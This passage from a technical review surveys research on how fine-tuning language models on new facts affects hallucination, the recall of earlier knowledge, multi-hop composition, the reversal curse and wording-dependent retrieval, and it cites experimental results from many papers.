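All these experiments measure how well a model learns new facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) measures what happens to the facts the model already knew. A hallucination here is a wrong answer that the model presents as true.

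They used simple questions built from Wikidata, a database of facts, and Google's PaLM 2-S model. To find out what it knew, they put each question to it with ten different prompts, each containing four example questions and answers. For each prompt, they recorded the answer the model gave when always choosing the most probable next token, and 16 more with some randomness. These 170 answers per question gave four categories:

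| Category | When the model gave the right answer | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always, without randomness | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes, without randomness | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only with randomness | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | Never | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

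They then trained the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about facts that weren't in those datasets. A correct answer therefore had to come from the model's earlier training.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. This makes sense, because it has to form a new association for each one. For a known fact, it only has to learn to give an answer it has already stored, and that skill carries over between questions.

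Accuracy on the test peaked after 5–10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. It then fell as the model learned the rest. Gekhman and colleagues fitted this formula to the results, with an R² of 0.86:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and u is the same for unknown examples. If half the set is known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned everything. Learning the unknown half therefore lowers accuracy by 4.2 points. In the actual run with this mixture, accuracy also fell 4.2 points, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

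This average understates the damage to well-known facts, because the model could never answer many of the test questions. When it trained only on unknown facts, an extreme case, its accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. When it trained on a natural mixture of all four categories, that accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 95.5%.

Stopping training early or removing the unknown examples prevents most of the damage. Both methods are useful for teaching a model a task, but neither helps with knowledge injection, because the model doesn't learn the new facts.

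Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is about 36% of all the questions, compared with 43% for ordinary training. It made far fewer mistakes but also declined to answer some questions it would have got right.

### Why learning one fact can damage another

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model learns to give answers that aren't based on what it learned in pre-training. The damage extended to kinds of question that were not in the training data, which supports this explanation. For example, training on where places are could make a model worse at naming a company's founder.

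In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a different cause. They first repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When the unknown facts were left out of training, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

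They then taught the model which country each of a set of invented places was in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by no more than 4 at any scale.

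If the problem were a lack of storage space, a million codes should have caused as much damage as a million names. If it were a general habit of guessing, the type of name shouldn't have mattered either. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones about similar-looking things. A simplified version of their theory is:

change in an answer's score for an old subject ≈ learning rate × push towards that answer × overlap between the new and old subjects

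The overlap is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two names. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents both Bergadena and Milan as cities. The representation of a code is less similar to that of Milan, so the same training with a code in place of Bergadena does little harm.

The researchers tested this by replacing one or two parts of the realistic names with pieces of code. With 10,000 facts, damage rose steadily with similarity to real cities:

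| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

These results are strong evidence against a general habit of guessing, but the model might still learn a narrower one, guessing only when a name looks like a city. Either way, this is a problem for specialised fields, where names tend to look alike. Belvarone, for example, ends like the real heart drugs amiodarone and dronedarone.

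### Similar wording and lost attention

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that damage can spread between similar questions as well as between similar names. They used invented biographies and ran CPT on some of them first, so they knew exactly which facts the model had already seen. Each biography gave a person's birth year, death year, university and subject of study.

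When every SFT example of one type of fact was new to the model, its accuracy on that type fell by more than half for people it already knew about. Including some known examples of the same type limited the drop. A small set of university questions with only new answers could therefore do more damage than a larger set that mixed new and known answers.

As the damage grew, the model also attended less to the person's name when it began its answer. A plausible reason is that an unfamiliar name provides little information, so the model learns to rely on the rest of the question. Training that penalised changes in the model's attention reduced the damage, which suggests that this shift is part of the cause.

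Dang and colleagues then tested reasoning tasks that resembled the training task in wording, meaning, both or neither. Learning new facts lowered accuracy by 26% on the original task. On tasks with similar wording, the drop was 19% when the meaning was the same and 17% when it was different. On tasks with different wording, it was only 6–7%, even when the meaning was the same.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found that fine-tuning can damage a model's recall after a single pass over the training data. They trained five Llama models on question-answer pairs sorted by how reliably each model could already recall the answers. Performance peaked at 240 examples and was up to 14% worse with 1,920. Training on facts the models couldn't recall did the most harm, even on questions they could reliably answer before. On the questions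 it had answered most reliably, Llama-3-70B scored 90% after training on facts it already recalled well, but 72% after training on facts it couldn't recall.

Much of the weight change from SFT wasn't useful. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,920 facts it didn't know, then reset the 20% of weights that had changed most to their original values. This undid more than 90% of the total change, yet average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 54.8%. Accuracy on the training questions also improved, so those changes weren't helping the model learn its training data. But the model was trained for only one pass, which is probably too few to learn many new facts. Resetting weights after a model has learned new facts might erase them.

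### Learning new facts without losing old ones

The most promising fix is Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation method. It first trains the model for one pass on known facts, to teach it the question format, and saves a copy. It then trains the model on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions, similar to the KL penalty in the CPT experiments on OLMo.

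With the penalty strength λ set to 1, accuracy on other well-known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary SFT. Penalising changes to the weights themselves worked much worse, as did LoRA. A possible reason, according to the theory, is that a small change to a weight can alter many answers and a large change can alter none.

With OLMo, a penalty for departing from the model's original predictions had prevented it from learning much. That penalty was ten times as strong as the one Kaplan and colleagues used, and the reference model hadn't practised answering questions. Kaplan and colleagues also tested learning on the training questions themselves, which is easier, so a model could pass and still fail on reworded questions.

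Another option is to update only the model's attention layers. This kept accuracy on old facts at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones, so the method is useful for teaching a format but not for adding knowledge. Updating only the feed-forward layers gave almost the same results as ordinary SFT, both in new facts learned and in old facts lost.

Dang and colleagues found that the order of training also matters. When the last 20% of the examples covered known facts, accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples throughout training worked less well. Ending with only 5% known facts still helped considerably. For a set of new drug labels, this would mean finishing with questions about familiar drugs, then checking whether the model could still answer questions about the new labels.

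### Longer answers

Most of this research uses one-line answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (*Stick to What You Know*, 2026) studied the longer replies used to train chat assistants. They split each reply into separate claims and checked whether Qwen 3 4B could already recall each one when asked in several ways. It could recall 79% of the claims that required factual knowledge. SFT was training it to state the other 21% even though it had not stored them.

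They then trained three versions with different shares of known claims, keeping the number of replies and refusals the same. Each version wrote biographies of 500 people:

| Known claims in training (%) | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 |
| 50 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 |

Gekhman and colleagues found a steady decline as the share of unknown facts increased, but Becker and colleagues didn't. In Becker's experiment, going from 50% known claims to none made almost no difference to accuracy. The large change came when every claim was known, mainly because the model refused to write about 214 of the people. That model made about 60% fewer unsupported claims than the 50% version, but also 37% fewer supported ones. Training only on known claims therefore teaches a model caution more than accuracy.

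### Is the question-answer format to blame?

Training on text other than question-answer pairs probably damages old facts too. CPT on plain biographies caused the same kind of loss in Pythia-160M, and the theory of overlapping names doesn't require the training text to be a question. CPT and fine-tuning on question-answer pairs change the same weights by the same rule, so both should damage old facts when new names resemble old ones.

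The question format could still make the damage worse when people ask the model questions. Dang and colleagues found that harm spreads through similar wording, and a thousand training examples that ask where something is located use the same wording as later questions about real places. Articles phrase facts in more varied ways and look less like questions. Researchers could test this by teaching one copy of a model new facts as articles and another copy the same facts as questions, until both had learned them equally well, then comparing how many old facts each had lost.

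The evidence against question-answer pairs is weaker for reasoning. Models trained on them can recall facts without being able to use them, as the example of the 72-year-old patient shows. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models trained on articles also reasoned poorly. Even with worked examples of reasoning with the new facts, they did much worse than when the same facts were in the prompt.

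## Biomedical facts that are memorised but not combined

A direct way to test whether a model can combine facts is to teach it two and ask a question that needs both. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) did this with biomedical question-answer pairs in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. Their models recalled nearly every fact but correctly answered fewer than one in five of the questions that required linking one fact to the next.

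### Chaining and intersection

In one example from Dai and colleagues, the model trains on two question-answer pairs. The answer to which gene or protein is expressed in embryo is IGFBP3, and the answer to which drug targets IGFBP3 is Mecasermin. The test question is which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in embryo. The answer is Mecasermin, but the question doesn't mention IGFBP3, so the model has to supply this "bridge" itself. Dai and colleagues call this a chaining question, while other researchers call it a two-hop question.

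An intersection question asks what two things have in common. For example, the model learns that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that ALB carries propiolactone, then has to name the protein that carries both. Its training also includes a distracting fact, that tinnitus is a side effect of acitretin.

The facts come from STaRK, a public knowledge base. Before training, the models could answer only 4–5% of the single-fact questions. They then trained on 1,000 facts at once for 50 passes, using LoRA and counting the loss on the answer tokens only:

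| Model | Single facts (%) | Chaining (%) | Intersection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4 | 10.2 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.3 | 12.6 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | 79.5 |

A second set of facts, about academic papers, gave the same pattern, with 5–8% on chaining and 93–98% on intersection.

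Intersection questions are easier because the model was already trained to give the right answer. It learned to answer "ALB" when asked what carries acitretin, so it can ignore propiolactone and still be correct. In the chaining question, the answer it was trained to give about embryos, "IGFBP3", is wrong. The intersection scores therefore measure recall of reworded facts more than the ability to combine them.

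Dilution can't explain the low chaining scores, because the models had already learned the answer tokens almost perfectly.

### Accuracy gap and time lag

Dai and colleagues call the difference between recall and use the "knowing–using gap" and measure it in two ways:

- Accuracy gap: accuracy on single facts at the end of training, minus accuracy on questions that combine them
- Time lag: the number of passes before the model reliably answers the combined question, minus the number before it recalls the single facts

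For Qwen2.5-3B, the accuracy gap on chaining is 99.7 − 11.4 = 88.3 points. To measure the lag between recalling facts and combining them, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model for each question, using only the facts it needed. "Reliably" means answering correctly after each of ten consecutive passes. With LoRA, Qwen2.5-3B recalled the facts after about 11 passes on average. In the runs where it learned to combine them, it did so after about 17, a lag of six. By the end of training, it correctly answered 32% of chaining questions with LoRA and 61% with full fine-tuning.

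These higher scores probably overstate how well the model combined facts. A copy trained only on the embryo and IGFBP3 questions has practised just two answers, and only one of them is a drug, so it could guess "Mecasermin" without going through IGFBP3. When the models trained on 100 or more facts together, chaining accuracy never exceeded 18%. The lag is therefore weaker evidence than the accuracy gap.

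### Copying a representation between layers

To find out why chaining fails, Dai and colleagues intervened inside the trained models. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, 36 of them in Qwen2.5-3B. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its representation, which the next layer builds on. Their technique, self-patching, works like this:

1. Run the chaining question and save the representation of "embryo" at one layer, say layer 27.
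2. Run the same question again, but at another layer, say layer 18, replace the representation of "embryo" with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run normally and check whether the answer is now "Mecasermin".
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The copied numbers come from the same model reading the same question, so they add no outside information. For 31.6–54.2% of chaining questions, depending on the model, copying between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. The most useful copies went from early or late layers into the middle ones. Copies into the last layers didn't help, probably because by then the model had moved the information it needed to the end of the question.

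Dai and colleagues conclude that training stores new facts in layers that allow direct recall, but that the middle layers, which combine facts, don't receive them in a usable form. Changes during training fit this account. In runs where Llama-3.1-8B eventually learned to chain two facts, copying between at least one pair of layers already gave the right answer in 73% of cases when the model first memorised the facts, compared with 12% without copying. As training continued, copying worked between more pairs of layers, until the model could answer without it. In unsuccessful runs, this progress stopped too early.

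The model stops getting better at chaining facts once it has memorised them, because the training loss is then close to zero. When the model gives "IGFBP3" a probability of 0.999, further training barely changes the weights. The question that requires chaining isn't in the training set, so a wrong answer to it doesn't raise the loss. Any improvement in chaining is a by-product of learning to recall the single facts.

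### Choosing layers with knowledge of the answer

The patching scores are an upper limit, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. They counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers worked, and the pair could be different for every question. Nobody could choose the right pair in practice without already knowing the answer. So many attempts also leave room for luck:

| Model | Pairs of layers | Chaining, unaided (%) | Chaining, any pair (%) |
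|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 10.2 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 784 | 12.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 784 | 7.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 12.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 18.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,296 | 11.4 | 54.2 |

The model with the fewest pairs scored lowest and the model with the most scored highest. This is consistent with luck playing a part, but the models also differ in other ways.

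As a control, the researchers copied in representations from unrelated questions, which raised Qwen2.5-3B's score only to 18.4%. But they copied each representation only into the layer it came from, which allowed 36 attempts per question instead of 1,296. A better control varied where in the question the copy was made. In about 500 runs where Qwen2.5-7B had memorised its facts but never combined them, copying at the named entity scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.14 at a random token. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain most of the recovery.

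Even so, no copy worked for 46–68% of the chaining questions, so storage in the wrong layers may be only part of the problem. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that copying later representations into earlier layers makes up for weak recall, by making the model more likely to retrieve the second fact. If so, the successful copies don't show that the fact was in the wrong place.

Asking the model to write out its steps (chain-of-thought) also helped with chaining, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score from 12.4% to 39.0% without anyone needing to know the answer. Once the model has written "IGFBP3", the rest of the task is a question it has practised. But the same prompt lowered its intersection score from 77.4% to 39.8%. The scoring rejected any output without the label "Answer:", so some of these failures may be due to format.

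### Making two layers agree

Dai and colleagues turned their explanation into a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD). It adds a term to the usual loss:

L = L_answer + λ ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h_mid is the representation of the entity named in the question, such as "embryo", halfway up the stack, and h_late is its representation three-quarters of the way up. The added term treats h_late as fixed, so it pulls the middle layer towards the late one. The method needs no chaining questions and no patching after training. These are the results with λ = 1:

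| Model | Chaining, ordinary training (%) | Chaining, LRSD (%) | Single facts, LRSD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5 | 16.6 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 18.7 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.9 | 10.6 | 98.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2 | 15.7 | 98.2 |

The gains were consistent across random seeds, but every model still got more than 80% of chaining questions wrong. It is also unclear whether LRSD works for the stated reason. In pilot runs on Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 gave 15.3%, and the reverse gave 15.9%. If both directions help, part of the benefit may come from just making layers more alike.

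*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found no benefit from LRSD on a related task. Shi changed one fact that a model already knew, such as a person's citizenship, then asked a two-step question whose second fact came from the model's original training. LRSD scored 11–25% across three models, compared with 30% for ordinary fine-tuning. Models trained with LRSD also retained 7–55% of the unrelated facts they had known, compared with 65–83% after ordinary fine-tuning. Replacing an old fact is different from adding two new ones, so this doesn't contradict the gains in chaining. But Dai and colleagues measured memorisation only on the new facts, so their results don't rule out a similar loss of unrelated facts.

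### Two trained facts without written steps

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) had already found that larger models fail in the same way. The study used 693 pairs of made-up facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and tested whether models could say where Russ's spouse was born. The models trained on 30 wordings of each question, and on two-step questions with answers for 450 of the pairs. On the other 243, all four models, including GPT-4o, still answered at chance level without chain-of-thought, but they did well with it.

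One experiment by Balesni and colleagues counts against the storage account. A model that looks up Russ's spouse and then her birthplace in a single run through its layers must find the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. If facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be about 50%. To force the right order, Balesni and colleagues trained only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and only higher layers on the second. Two-step accuracy stayed near chance. Training in stages also weakened recall, so the test isn't perfect, but it suggests that putting facts in suitable layers is not enough for the model to combine them.

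The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also sometimes succeeded when one of the facts came from their original training. In 17 sets of such questions, Llama 3 8B averaged about 20% without chain-of-thought, compared with about 65% when asked for the older fact directly. The question about belvarone and clarithromycin also relies on one fact from original training.

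Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model has to use the bridge, "Hay", in two ways. Training on the first fact teaches it to produce "Hay" as an answer, while training on the second teaches it what follows when it reads "Hay". A representation that is good for producing a name may not work for looking up another fact.

Shi found strong evidence for this explanation. Shi trained a model on the fact that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then asked about the head of state of that person's country. In a middle layer, Shi replaced the representation of the phrase describing the country with the one the model forms when it reads "This is about Japan". Across several training methods, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%. The model could therefore carry out the second step, but training had not given it a usable version of the first answer.

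Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, trains the model to represent the phrase the same way as the new country's name, while keeping its representations of other people's countries unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on two-step questions from 30% to 71%. The same model scored 54% on the corresponding questions about its original facts. In the 14-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 38% to 78%.

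This is a far larger gain than LRSD's, but the method only works if the model already knows the bridge, because the target is the model's own reading of the name. A model that has never seen the name "belvarone" has no useful reading of it to copy. Shi's tests also took the second fact from the model's original training, so they don't show whether LEGIBLE would work for two new facts, such as those about IGFBP3 and Mecasermin.

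### Learning to look up a second fact

Experiments on models trained from scratch on invented facts help explain why the second step fails. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an eight-layer transformer learned 40,000 single facts and many two-step examples. It could answer new two-step questions if their second fact had been the second step in some training example, but failed if it had seen that fact only on its own.

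Zhang and colleagues trace this to the upper layers. For a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only output it. For a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up a second fact, but they have learned to do this only for facts used in two-step examples. The researchers therefore ran the text through the same layers twice, so that the second lookup used the same weights as the first. Accuracy reached 97% when only the second fact was missing from the two-step examples, and 84% when both were. With ordinary language instead of symbols, the figures were 79% and 66%.

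Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether it matters which tokens count towards the loss, one of the differences between SFT and CPT. They designed three models that pass the bridge to a second run through the layers as if it were a word. When the loss covered only the answer, two of the three answered new two-step questions almost perfectly. When it covered every token, accuracy rose and then declined, even though the model still recalled both facts. Token weighting can therefore affect how well a model combines facts, at least in a small artificial setting. It is unlikely to be the main reason ordinary transformers fail to combine them, because Dai's models also trained on answers alone and still failed.

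### Larger models

Dai's models have at most 8 billion parameters, and models of this size are poor at combining facts even when the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave newly trained models prompts stating, for example, that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The models then had to complete a sentence giving Bob's birth year. There were three possible years, so guessing would score 33%. Even the best 8-billion-parameter models scored only about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of other text were added. Dai's chaining scores would be easier to interpret alongside the same models' scores with both facts in the prompt.

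More capable models are much better at combining facts from their original training. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 46%. Gemini's score rose to 60% when 300 meaningless filler tokens followed the question, apparently because they gave it more room to compute.

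This progress may not carry over to facts added by fine-tuning. GPT-4o scored at chance in the experiment with Russ and Hay. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also reports nearly perfect recall of single facts but chance-level accuracy on two-step questions at every model size tested. Adding two-step questions to the fine-tuning data barely helped.

### Facts that work in only one direction

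Models can fail to recall even a single fact when a question reverses the order in which they learned it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." Given the description, the largest GPT-3 model produced the correct name 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it produced the correct description only 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, the model given a description assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

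Training on thirty wordings of each fact didn't teach the models to reverse it, because every wording kept the same order. Presenting the material as instructions for answering questions didn't help either. Llama models trained this way scored above 80% in the trained order and below 7% in the reverse order, so the failure isn't specific to plain sentences or to question-answer pairs. A model can easily reverse a fact when the sentence stating it is in the prompt.

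This happens because training a model to predict "Hawthorne" after the title of the work makes the name more probable in that context, but doesn't directly make the title more probable after the name. SFT has the same problem with belvarone, because the model is never trained to produce the drug's name. If someone asks which gout drug patients must not combine with strong CYP3A4 inhibitors, the model may fail to name belvarone. CPT also trains the model to predict the drug's name, but this helps only if the documents mention the interaction before the name.

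An early remedy, used in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), was to train on each text backwards as well as forwards while keeping names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on reversed questions from almost zero to about 50%. The paper also proves that the method works in a one-layer transformer, assuming that a relation and its reverse have exactly opposite representations. That assumption is plausible for "husband" and "wife", but may not hold for a drug and the enzyme that breaks it down.

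A model can recall a fact in both directions without having connected the two. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Gemma-3 4B to restore missing words in sentences about invented celebrities, which raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 45%. But the training worked only if the model sometimes had to restore the name that the reversed question would ask for. Inside the model, the two directions of a fact were no more closely related than two unrelated facts. The model seemed to have stored the two directions separately, so correcting one later might leave the other wrong.

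## Facts that can be retrieved in one wording and not in another

Even a change much smaller than reversing the question can stop a model from retrieving a fact it has learned. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a small model that almost always completed "The capital of X is" correctly but never gave the right answer after "- Capital of X:".

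As in the Train-Attention experiment, such a failure could mean that the model learned the fact only weakly, or that it learned the fact well but did not learn how to respond to that wording. Ordinary training teaches the fact and its wording together, so Jang and colleagues split the training into two stages.

### Practising the wordings first

They made up 2,000 pairs of countries and capitals and divided them in half. In the first stage, they trained two copies of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, on the same 1,000 pairs. One copy trained only on statements of the pairs, while the other trained on each pair in five wordings: a statement, a short entry ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B.").

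In the second stage, both copies had identical training on the other 1,000 pairs, always written as statements. They saw each new fact about eleven times, scattered through Wikipedia text. Any difference in how well they retrieved the new facts must therefore come from the first stage. These are the results for 300 of the new facts, averaged over eight runs:

| Prompt | First stage with statements only (%) | First stage with five wordings (%) |
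|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |

After four times as many training updates on the new facts, the statement-only model still scored 0% on "- Capital of X:".

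The practice in the first stage helped even when its content was useless. When Jang and colleagues paired every country with another country's capital, the model later averaged 68.1% on the new facts with the two prompts "- Capital of X:" and "The capital of X:". The score was 94.4% with practice on currencies and 1.2% with statements alone. The model had evidently learned something about the wordings that didn't depend on any particular fact, or even on the facts being true.

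Training on the five wordings for some of the new facts also helped the model retrieve the rest. When 20% of the new facts appeared in those wordings, accuracy on "- Capital of X:" reached 74.4% for facts that the model had seen only as statements. With 5%, accuracy was 38.1%, but it was only 0.3% when the same 5% were rewritten as differently worded statements instead. For a collection of drug labels, this suggests that training on questions about a fraction of the drugs could make facts about the others easier to retrieve.

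However, the practice had only a limited effect on other wordings. "- Capital of X:" differs from one practised wording only by a hyphen. "X's capital is" and "X capital:" share no two neighbouring tokens with any practised wording, and accuracy on them stayed below 25%. Accuracy on one ordinary paraphrase fell. The model seems to have learned to answer after a few kinds of phrase, rather than to answer questions about capitals in general.

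### The state just before the answer

The end of the prompt mattered most. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised the statement-only model's accuracy from 0% to 94.8%. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt made little difference.

Jang and colleagues examined the model's internal representation of the prompt's last token, which they call the context state and from which the model predicts the answer. When they replaced the early-layer state produced by "- Capital of X:" with the one produced by "The capital of X is", accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap lowered accuracy on the trained statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Replacing the representation of the country's name had no effect.

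A substitute state from another country's prompt gave 95.1%, and one from a prompt about a currency gave 94.6%. Since neither prompt was about the country in question, the answer must already have been in the model's weights rather than supplied by the swap.

Changing the colon to "is" works about as well as the swap, so in these early layers the swap may do little more than make the model behave as if the prompt had ended in "is". By the seventh layer, a state from "The weather today is" restored only 2% of answers, while states from prompts about other countries still restored about 70%, so the state must by then contain more than information about the last word.

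In a further experiment, Jang and colleagues trained the model on the same statements but shifted its context state during training towards the states that other wordings produce. They then tested it without any shift. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after normal training and 10.0% after random shifts of the same size. So the state a model is in when it learns a fact affects which prompts can retrieve it later. They hadn't used this test prompt to calculate the shift, but the wordings they did use also ended in colons, so the prompt was similar to them.

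### Would heavier weights have helped?

Unlike the experiments on news articles, this one provides evidence against dilution. The loss counted every token equally, including the surrounding Wikipedia text, and the model still learned to produce the capitals in the trained sentence. It had almost nothing left to learn from those tokens, so giving them more weight would not have been enough to make "- Capital of X:" work.

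Dilution could still matter at an earlier point, for example when a dose appears only once in a long document.

In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested token weighting more directly. They trained Llama-2-7B on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. In one run, they gave a weight of 1 to tokens that appeared in answers to likely questions and 0.5 to all others. The model produced an average of 32.7% of the words in each correct answer, up only slightly from 31.6%, and another measure of overlap fell slightly.

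This change in the token weights was mild. It would raise the facts' share of the gradient from 11% to 20% in the invented 100-token passage, while the oracle in the Train-Attention experiment gave the facts the entire gradient. But ordinary CPT on these articles continued until the model could predict them almost perfectly, so dilution should have faded even without the change in weights.

### Questions before documents

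Jiang and colleagues call the underlying problem the "perplexity curse". After ten passes over the film articles, the model's perplexity on them was close to 1, so it had practically memorised them. It still answered only 27.6% of questions about them correctly, compared with 72.2% when the article was in the prompt.

Recall rose steadily as perplexity fell, unlike in the experiment where OLMo trained on revised Wikipedia pages. One likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues mixed in 64 question-answer pairs after noticing that models trained only on articles stopped answering in the expected format. OLMo also never came close to memorising its pages.

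CPT followed by SFT on questions about 1,720 other films, the standard recipe, raised accuracy only to 30.3%. Jiang and colleagues' alternative, pre-instruction-tuning, trains the model on the questions and articles about those other films before training it on the new articles. This gave 45.4% accuracy, or 48.1% when training began with the questions alone. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the standard recipe gave 46.4% and pre-instruction-tuning gave 62.7%.

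Accuracy on the new films was 38.2% when the model saw the questions about each practice film before the article, but 27.2%, no better than with no practice, when it saw them after the article. The order mattered much less when the model cycled through all the practice films three times, with accuracy of 45.9% for questions first and 43.2% for articles first.

Jang's results help explain why this works. In both experiments, the model practised retrieving other facts before it learned the ones in the test, and the new facts were then easier to retrieve. But practice with questions alone, without the matching articles, raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy only from 27.6% to 28.6%. The model also had to learn how questions relate to sentences in an article. For example, the sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" in the *Oppenheimer* article doesn't repeat the film's title, whereas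 Jang's statements always put the country's name close to its capital.

Pre-instruction-tuning helps even when the practice articles and the test questions are on different subjects, though it helps more when the subjects match. With practice articles on subjects other than film, it gave 36.9% on the film questions, compared with 23.6% for the standard recipe.

### Memorised biographies

A fact can also be hard to retrieve because the model hasn't connected it to the name in the question. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, with the sentences in a fixed order. They then trained the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

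The models had memorised the biographies, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. On questions about people in the test half, they averaged 9.7%. More than half of that accuracy came from birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A larger model and over 1,000 passes didn't fix the problem.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's employer from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. Accuracy was about 2%, close to guessing, until just before the employer's name, where it rose to almost 100%. The model had learned to predict the employer from the preceding details, such as the birth date and university, and not from the person's name, so a question that gives only the name doesn't retrieve the employer. A model trained on the belvarone label could similarly learn that "10 mg" follows a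 phrase about kidney impairment without connecting that dose to belvarone.

This fault differs from the one in Jang's experiment, where the model could retrieve the capital from the country's name if the prompt ended the right way. It is also easier to prevent than to repair. Mixing questions about half of the people into training from the start gave 86.6% accuracy on questions about the other half. Training on five biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order, gave 96.6% even when the questions were added later.

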